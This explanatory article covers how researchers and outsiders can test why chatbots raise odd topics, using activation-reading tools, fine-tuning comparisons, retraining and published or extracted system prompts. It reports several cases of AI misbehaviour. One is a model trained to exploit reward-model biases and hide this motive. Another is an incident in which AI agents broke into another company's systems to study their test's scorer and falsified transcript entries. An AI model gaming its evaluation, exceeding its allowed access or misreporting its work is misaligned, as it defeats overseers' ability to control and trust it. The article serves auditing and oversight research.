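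Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness is built into the method. The description used to rebuild the activations has to distinguish them from others, but it can do that without being true. This is a good reason to distrust a single sentence from the verbalizer, but a weaker objection to the language-switching diagnosis, which relied on descriptions that repeated a theme across many tokens and named the right language in all five transcripts.

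The two models could also develop a private code, in which a false phrase helps the reconstructor because both have learned what it stands for. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that such codes consistently appeared in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth. They seem to matter less in the autoencoders people actually use. Changing the words should break a code that depends on exact wording, but rewording the Claude descriptions or translating them into French caused only small drops in the share of variance explained. Denamganaï also found that rewording did little harm.

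Extra training can reduce false claims, but it has side effects. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accurate statements about the text, which substantially improved accuracy when they used it briefly at the end of training. When they used it throughout, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, since a vague claim is rarely false. Even the brief version made the autoencoder less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had injected into the model's activations, which is a serious drawback for anyone investigating a planted topic.

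### The chocolate model, with and without its training data

Anthropic also tested whether natural language autoencoders could help uncover the motive of the chocolate model, which researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal this. An auditing agent run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model and wrote a report. To succeed, the agent had to do more than notice chocolate in a recipe; it had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited known flaws in reward models.

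Anthropic reports that auditing agents without access to the model's training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time when they had a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned reward-model biases. This is a real gain, but most audits still failed, and the autoencoder didn't help agents find significantly more of the model's individual habits.

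When agents could search the training data, the autoencoder's benefit depended on which data they had. It improved the success rate of agents that could search all of the data. But agents did better still when they could search only the pretraining text, the large collection from which the model had first learned, and the autoencoder gave them no further benefit. The pretraining text included fake research papers about the biases. Agents with only this text often searched for "reward model" and found the papers almost at once. Agents with all of the data tended to search the later training examples instead, because they expected to find the problem there.

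Anthropic trained the autoencoder on generic text without the fake papers, so it couldn't have memorized them during that training. But its verbalizer started as a copy of the chocolate model, so it inherited whatever that model had learned from them. A description that mentions the papers may therefore come partly from this inherited knowledge and not from the activations being described. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to know what the model learned, but it matters more to one who wants to know what the model was using when it wrote a particular recipe.

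The choice of layer mattered too. The output of an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so an investigator who had examined only that layer would have missed the motive.

### A concept can be present without being the cause

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether reading activations helps identify what caused a behaviour. They first collected thousands of odd replies, mostly to real users' prompts, and edited the prompts to see which changes affected the replies. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, a public model from Google, misdescribed code that generates random numbers. It made the same mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused the mistake.

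They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcripts and asked it to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use a natural language autoencoder or one of two other tools for reading activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models they studied. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But among the edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of cases.

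A description that mentions South Africa, like an accurate report by the chatbot, would not show what activated the concept. If the suspected cause is in the prompt, editing the prompt and counting the replies that mention South Africa is a better test. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations cost only about one or two dollars each.

Their test excluded tools that change activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. Interpretability can provide stronger evidence when researchers are allowed to make such changes. It is also more likely to be worth the effort when no change to the prompt removes the behaviour, as one would expect if training caused it.

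### Comparing a model before and after training

Grok told Mediaite that a fine-tuning update in May 2025 had given too much weight to the topic of white genocide. A company with both versions of the model could test a claim like this by giving them the same text and subtracting one set of activations from the other:

difference = activations after fine-tuning − activations before

This makes sense only if the later model is a further-trained version of the earlier one, since the numbers in unrelated models don't correspond.

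Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried this on 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They then looked for the words most strongly associated with the difference, and added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write.

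One of the models was trained only on lists of numbers, using a method known to give models a preference for cats. The ten tokens that its difference promoted most included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers amplified the difference, the model brought up cats in response to an unrelated request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, offering "a cozy cat coffee".

The researchers gave these results to an agent and asked it to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. Using five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. The best agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. For more detailed descriptions of the training, the figures were 30% and 1%.

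Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined the two methods by having an autoencoder describe the activation differences. They tested this on models that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

However, these results come from unusually narrow training. Minder and colleagues retrained some models on 40,000 fine-tuning texts mixed with varying amounts of ordinary web text. Adding a tenth as much web text as fine-tuning text greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent could reliably identify even the general subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left few traces or none.

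A clear trace of South Africa would therefore be good evidence that an update had concentrated on the subject, but finding no trace would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't. Finding none would still count against the explanation Grok gave Mediaite if the supposed update had consisted mostly of text about South Africa. We would learn little from a missing trace in the case of a habit like ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, because OpenAI trained the Nerdy personality alongside many other things.

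### Suppressing the topic

Sparse autoencoders can identify a feature for a topic, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic amplified in Golden Gate Claude. Researchers can suppress a feature by subtracting its contribution from the activations while the model runs. If the output then changes as they predicted, the feature was doing what they thought.

Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This change is much stronger evidence than a description that mentions Texas, because if the researchers had misinterpreted the feature, the model would probably not have answered "Sacramento".

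Suppressing a South Africa feature in Grok would be less informative. A model presumably needs to represent South Africa in order to write about it, so suppressing the feature should reduce Grok's digressions whether they came from training or from a hidden instruction. To test the claim that training caused them, researchers would have to remove only what the training had added.

Minder and colleagues came close to doing this. While a fine-tuned model processed text, they replaced the part of its activations that lay along the before-and-after difference with the corresponding part from the earlier model:

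new activations = fine-tuned activations − their part along the difference + the earlier model's part along the difference

In all three models tested, this made the model worse at predicting the texts it was fine-tuned on. In two of the three, it also made the model better at predicting unrelated web text. The third became slightly worse at predicting web text, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions hurt those predictions about as much, so that result is hard to interpret.

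This gives "over-weighted" a measurable meaning. The fine-tuning had added something that helped with its own subject and, in two of the models, hurt performance elsewhere. To test a chatbot this way, engineers could make the same replacement while it answers ordinary requests and count how often it still mentions the topic. They should also try replacements along unrelated directions, in case any disturbance of that size reduces the count.

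Interventions can also have side effects. After the line about the carrot, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in a description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This worked only about half the time. In some replies the model didn't use "rabbit" but wrote something odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". If suppressing a topic made a chatbot's writing this strange, the chatbot could mention the topic less because its writing had become incoherent, not because the researchers had removed the cause.

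A successful intervention can also have more than one interpretation. In another of their experiments, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The user asked for an odd number, but Claude almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model to match, it gave odd numbers much more often. They took this as evidence that the description had captured what Claude believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the steering may have worked like a new instruction in the prompt. The effect was also fragile, since the original behaviour could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public programming interface.

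### Finding the examples and training without them

Even a clear trace of a topic in a model doesn't identify the training examples that produced it. Investigators can search the training data for words or patterns, as Anthropic did for English prompts with answers in other languages. But a search finds only the patterns they think to look for, and it doesn't separate harmful examples from harmless ones that look similar. For example, a search for English prompts with Russian answers would also return requests to translate a sentence into Russian.

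Training-data attribution tries to estimate how much each example contributed to a particular reply. Many versions use gradients. The gradient for a text is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, that gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that text more likely. If an example and the reply have similar gradients, learning from the example should also have made the reply more likely. For one small step of training, the effect is roughly:

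increase in the reply's log-probability ≈ step size × (gradient for the reply · gradient for the example)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose a toy model has only two weights, and the gradient for an unwanted Russian reply is (2, −1). An example with the gradient (1, −1) gives 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3, so learning from it makes the reply more likely. An example with the gradient (−1, 1) gives −3, so learning from it makes the reply less likely.

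For a large model, this means comparing enormous lists for a huge number of examples, so the software has to take shortcuts. The estimate also assumes small, separate steps. If 5,000 faulty examples all reinforce the same habit, removing any one may change nothing, although removing all of them would end the habit. High-scoring examples are therefore best treated as possible causes.

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected examples, as OpenAI could retrain without the Nerdy reward. Starting from a version saved before fine-tuning, Anthropic would train one copy on all the examples and another without the faulty ones. A third copy, trained with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed instead, would show whether removing any data has the same effect. Suppose the copies answered 12, 1 and 11 of 1,000 English prompts in a foreign language. These invented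 figures would suggest that the faulty examples caused most of the language switching. Anthropic would again need to train several copies of each kind.

Retraining can show that a set of examples was necessary for a habit, but not what the model learned from them. Claude might have learned to look for traces of a user's native language, or to switch languages when a prompt sounds translated. Comparing the original model's activations with those of the retrained copies would help distinguish these possibilities. If descriptions of the activations mentioned the user's native language just as often in a copy that never switched, that concept alone could not explain the switching.

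Few people can run the full set of tests. Reading or changing activations requires access to the model's weights, a before-and-after comparison requires a saved earlier version of the model, and attribution and retraining also require the training data. Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the trained autoencoder generates up to about 500 tokens for every token it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one over every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so investigators have to choose which parts of a long conversation to examine.

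## Can anyone outside the company check its explanation?

Most tests that could settle why a chatbot raised a topic require records that only its maker has. The public therefore usually gets the explanation from the company and has to decide how much of it to believe.

A company's account is testimony, just as the chatbot's is. Its staff can read old prompts, logs and training scores, which the chatbot can't, so their account can be far better informed. But they also have an interest in the answer, as xAI did when it called the May 2025 change unauthorized. OpenAI's account of the goblins is more credible in one respect, because OpenAI blamed its own training. But it risked little by admitting this, since the goblins amused many people and OpenAI could end the story by announcing that the investigation had given it new tools for auditing its models.

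A company can also apply a vague explanation to later problems. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that Grok later questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews, and that xAI attributed this to the same unauthorized change. The instruction that Grok recited to Tufekci concerned only South Africa, so even if it was real, it wouldn't obviously explain doubts about the Holocaust. Because xAI never published the change, nobody outside the company can tell whether it accounts for them.

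### What the companies have published

| Case | What the company disclosed | What it has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Grok and South Africa (xAI) | When someone changed the prompt, and that the change broke company rules | The text of the change, who made it and how it got past review |
| Grok's antisemitic posts (xAI) | The lines it blamed and how long they were active | The results of its ablations |
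| ChatGPT's goblins (OpenAI) | Goblin mentions by personality, and how often the reward favoured creature words | The replies and scores behind the percentages, and the size of the reward's effect |
| Claude's switches of language (Anthropic) | Descriptions of Claude's activations, and the kind of faulty training data it found | How many faulty examples there were, and any test of a model trained without them |
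| Claude's advice to sleep (Anthropic) | An employee's remark that it is a "character tic" | A cause |

OpenAI published far more than xAI did in May, but outsiders can check only its arithmetic, not the counts behind it. Its report even omits passages from the Nerdy prompt, so nobody can reuse the exact text from the report. Anthropic released the code for its natural language autoencoders and a website where people can try them on several open models. Other researchers can use these to test the method, but not to repeat the diagnosis of Claude.

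Publishing a prompt can expose a problem before the company is ready to discuss it. For example, the ban on goblins appeared twice in Codex's public prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

### Grok's prompts on GitHub

After the South Africa episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a dated history of every edit. Platformer called this a welcome step "if the company sticks with it".

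For a while, xAI published a collection of its system prompts. In November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), the collection included prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the Grok bot on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as text that xAI adds to requests from outside developers. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared AI companies and found no similar openness about the main models of OpenAI, Google, Meta or three Chinese developers.

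The collection had already proved unreliable, however. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. If the line came from retired instructions, as xAI claimed, that would explain the gap, but anyone who relied on GitHub while Grok was making the posts would have been studying the wrong text. Willison also criticized xAI for updating the collection by hand and suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use.

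xAI could publish changes promptly when it chose to. By 15 July, as Willison recorded, it had put on GitHub the edits meant to stop Grok from looking up its own surname or Musk's opinions.

There is little evidence about later updates. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, listed the last change as six months earlier but described the collection as "actively updated". Either xAI had not changed any of these prompts for half a year, which would be surprising given how often it edited them in July 2025, or it had stopped publishing the changes. It may have resumed publishing them since. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products, so he had either stopped counting xAI or overlooked it.

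Even an up-to-date collection can't prove that the published text is the one in use. GitHub shows what xAI uploaded and when, but Grok reads a copy on xAI's servers, along with any text that other software adds. An outsider can still test whether the published prompt could account for the behaviour. In an invented example, someone asks the public chatbot 300 questions unrelated to lighthouses, then uses the company's programming interface to ask the same model the same questions with the published prompt. If lighthouses appear in 45 of the public replies and none of the others, the public rate is 15%, while the underlying rate with the published prompt is probably less than 1%. Something besides the published prompt must then be affecting the public version. If lighthouses appear in 45 replies from each, the published prompt may be the one in use, but a different prompt with the same effect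 would produce the same result.

### Asking the model for its prompt

Some people try to get the prompt from the model instead of the company. When OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for its instructions in several ways, got the same text each time, and concluded that it was probably real. This is good reasoning, because a model inventing a long prompt would be unlikely to invent the same one every time. But a model could also repeat the wrong text consistently if it had learned an old prompt in training or kept finding one through a web search. Even a genuine copy may leave out other text in the context, and it doesn't show which line, if any, caused a digression.

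A chatbot's refusal to show its prompt is hard to interpret. In July 2025, a Grok 4 Heavy subscriber asked for its prompt, and Grok replied that it was unable to show it. The subscriber asked whether this was because the prompt contained instructions not to reveal it, and Grok answered "Yes." Willison first reported this as a deliberate restriction, but later added that the website might have failed to display the formatting marks in the prompt. If so, Grok agreed with the subscriber's explanation when the real cause was a display fault it couldn't detect.

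An outsider can occasionally get the system prompt without asking the model. Claude Code sends its system prompt from the user's own computer, so Willison was able to intercept it. This shows what the program sent, but Anthropic's servers could still add something to it afterward.

### What each level of access can settle

A digression can come from the system prompt, other text in the context, training, steering or a fault in the serving software. How many of these causes an outsider can test depends on what the company makes available.

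| Access | What an outsider can confirm | What an outsider can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public replies | That the chatbot raises the topic unprompted | The user's stored memories, if the topic also appears in a new account |
| Programming access | That a known prompt is enough to bring out the topic | Memories and search results, if the topic appears without them |
| Open weights | That the trained model raises the topic by itself | Hidden text, steering and the company's software, as causes in the outsider's own runs |
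| Internal logs and training records | Any of the five causes, if the records are complete and the company can rerun the model | Any of the five, on the same conditions |

Outsiders can establish from a chatbot's public replies that something is wrong. Engadget notes that CNBC reproduced Grok's South Africa digressions, so the story no longer depended on screenshots. But outsiders couldn't tell from the replies alone which of the five causes was responsible.

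With programming access, an outsider can properly test the effect of any prompt they supply by removing it, but they can't be sure the model receives no other text. In August 2025 Willison sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's programming interface and got the right date, which the model could hardly have learned in training. When he added his own system prompt, "speak french", the model still gave the date, but in French. OpenAI was evidently adding text that his prompt did not replace.

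Another programmer, Tommy Hughes, got GPT-5 to recite what looked like that hidden text, including an "oververbosity" setting of 3. Willison then asked the model for its oververbosity setting without giving the number, and it answered about 3 out of 10. This is only modest evidence that the text is real, since a model that was guessing could easily have picked 3. But if a chatbot keeps bringing up lighthouses when the system prompt is empty, the topic may still come from a hidden prompt.

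Open weights remove this problem, because outsiders can run the model on their own machines and control all of its input. If it still brings up lighthouses, the habit comes from the weights. However, outsiders can test only the version they have. xAI has released the weights of Grok-1, an early model, but outsiders can't use them to find out what a later Grok was doing on X in 2025.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

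Outsiders occasionally get to read a company's internal records. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they saw during six days on OpenAI's premises.

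They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so they couldn't change one factor and see whether the model behaved differently.

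The first set of about 285 transcripts was a poor sample because OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in, which would tend to leave out agents that had done something else. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. People investigating why a chatbot raises an odd topic could check a company's logs in much the same way, by collecting the chatbot's public replies and asking the company for its stored copy of each.

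METR concluded that the break-in "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the program that scored the agents' test, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that this was the most common reason in the reasoning traces of agents that joined in. The traces are better evidence than answers to later questions would have been, because the agents wrote them while they were working and nobody had asked them to justify themselves. But models can leave influences out of their traces, as Young found in an experiment with hints, so the investigators learned only which reasons the agents wrote down.

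METR calls its answers preliminary and is less confident in them than in its findings about simpler incidents. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model made mistakes that the team missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the team. Agents had also falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, although all the falsified entries the team found were small and obvious.

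The investigation's independence had limits too. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report marks. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, has.

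METR's work also wasn't a check on OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI wrote its own report, which the investigators didn't see before publication and had no mandate to verify. Their remit also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, which is the kind of question OpenAI tried to answer about the goblins. Six days with transcripts would not have been enough to answer it.

### What companies have to report

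Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report a model's system prompt to the EU's AI Office, but not to the public, under a measure that the Future of Life Institute quotes. The report must also describe how they intend the model to behave, including the principles it should follow and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. A regulator could compare the prompt with a suspicious reply, but the report might never include a line that someone added to the prompt for a single day.

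Whether a company must report an incident depends on the harm involved. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It defines these as deaths or serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Grok's praise of Hitler might conceivably count as such a breach, but an unprompted mention of goblins in a reply about software would not count as a serious incident. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a higher bar and mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. Neither law's incident-reporting rules would require Anthropic to explain why Claude keeps telling people to go to bed.
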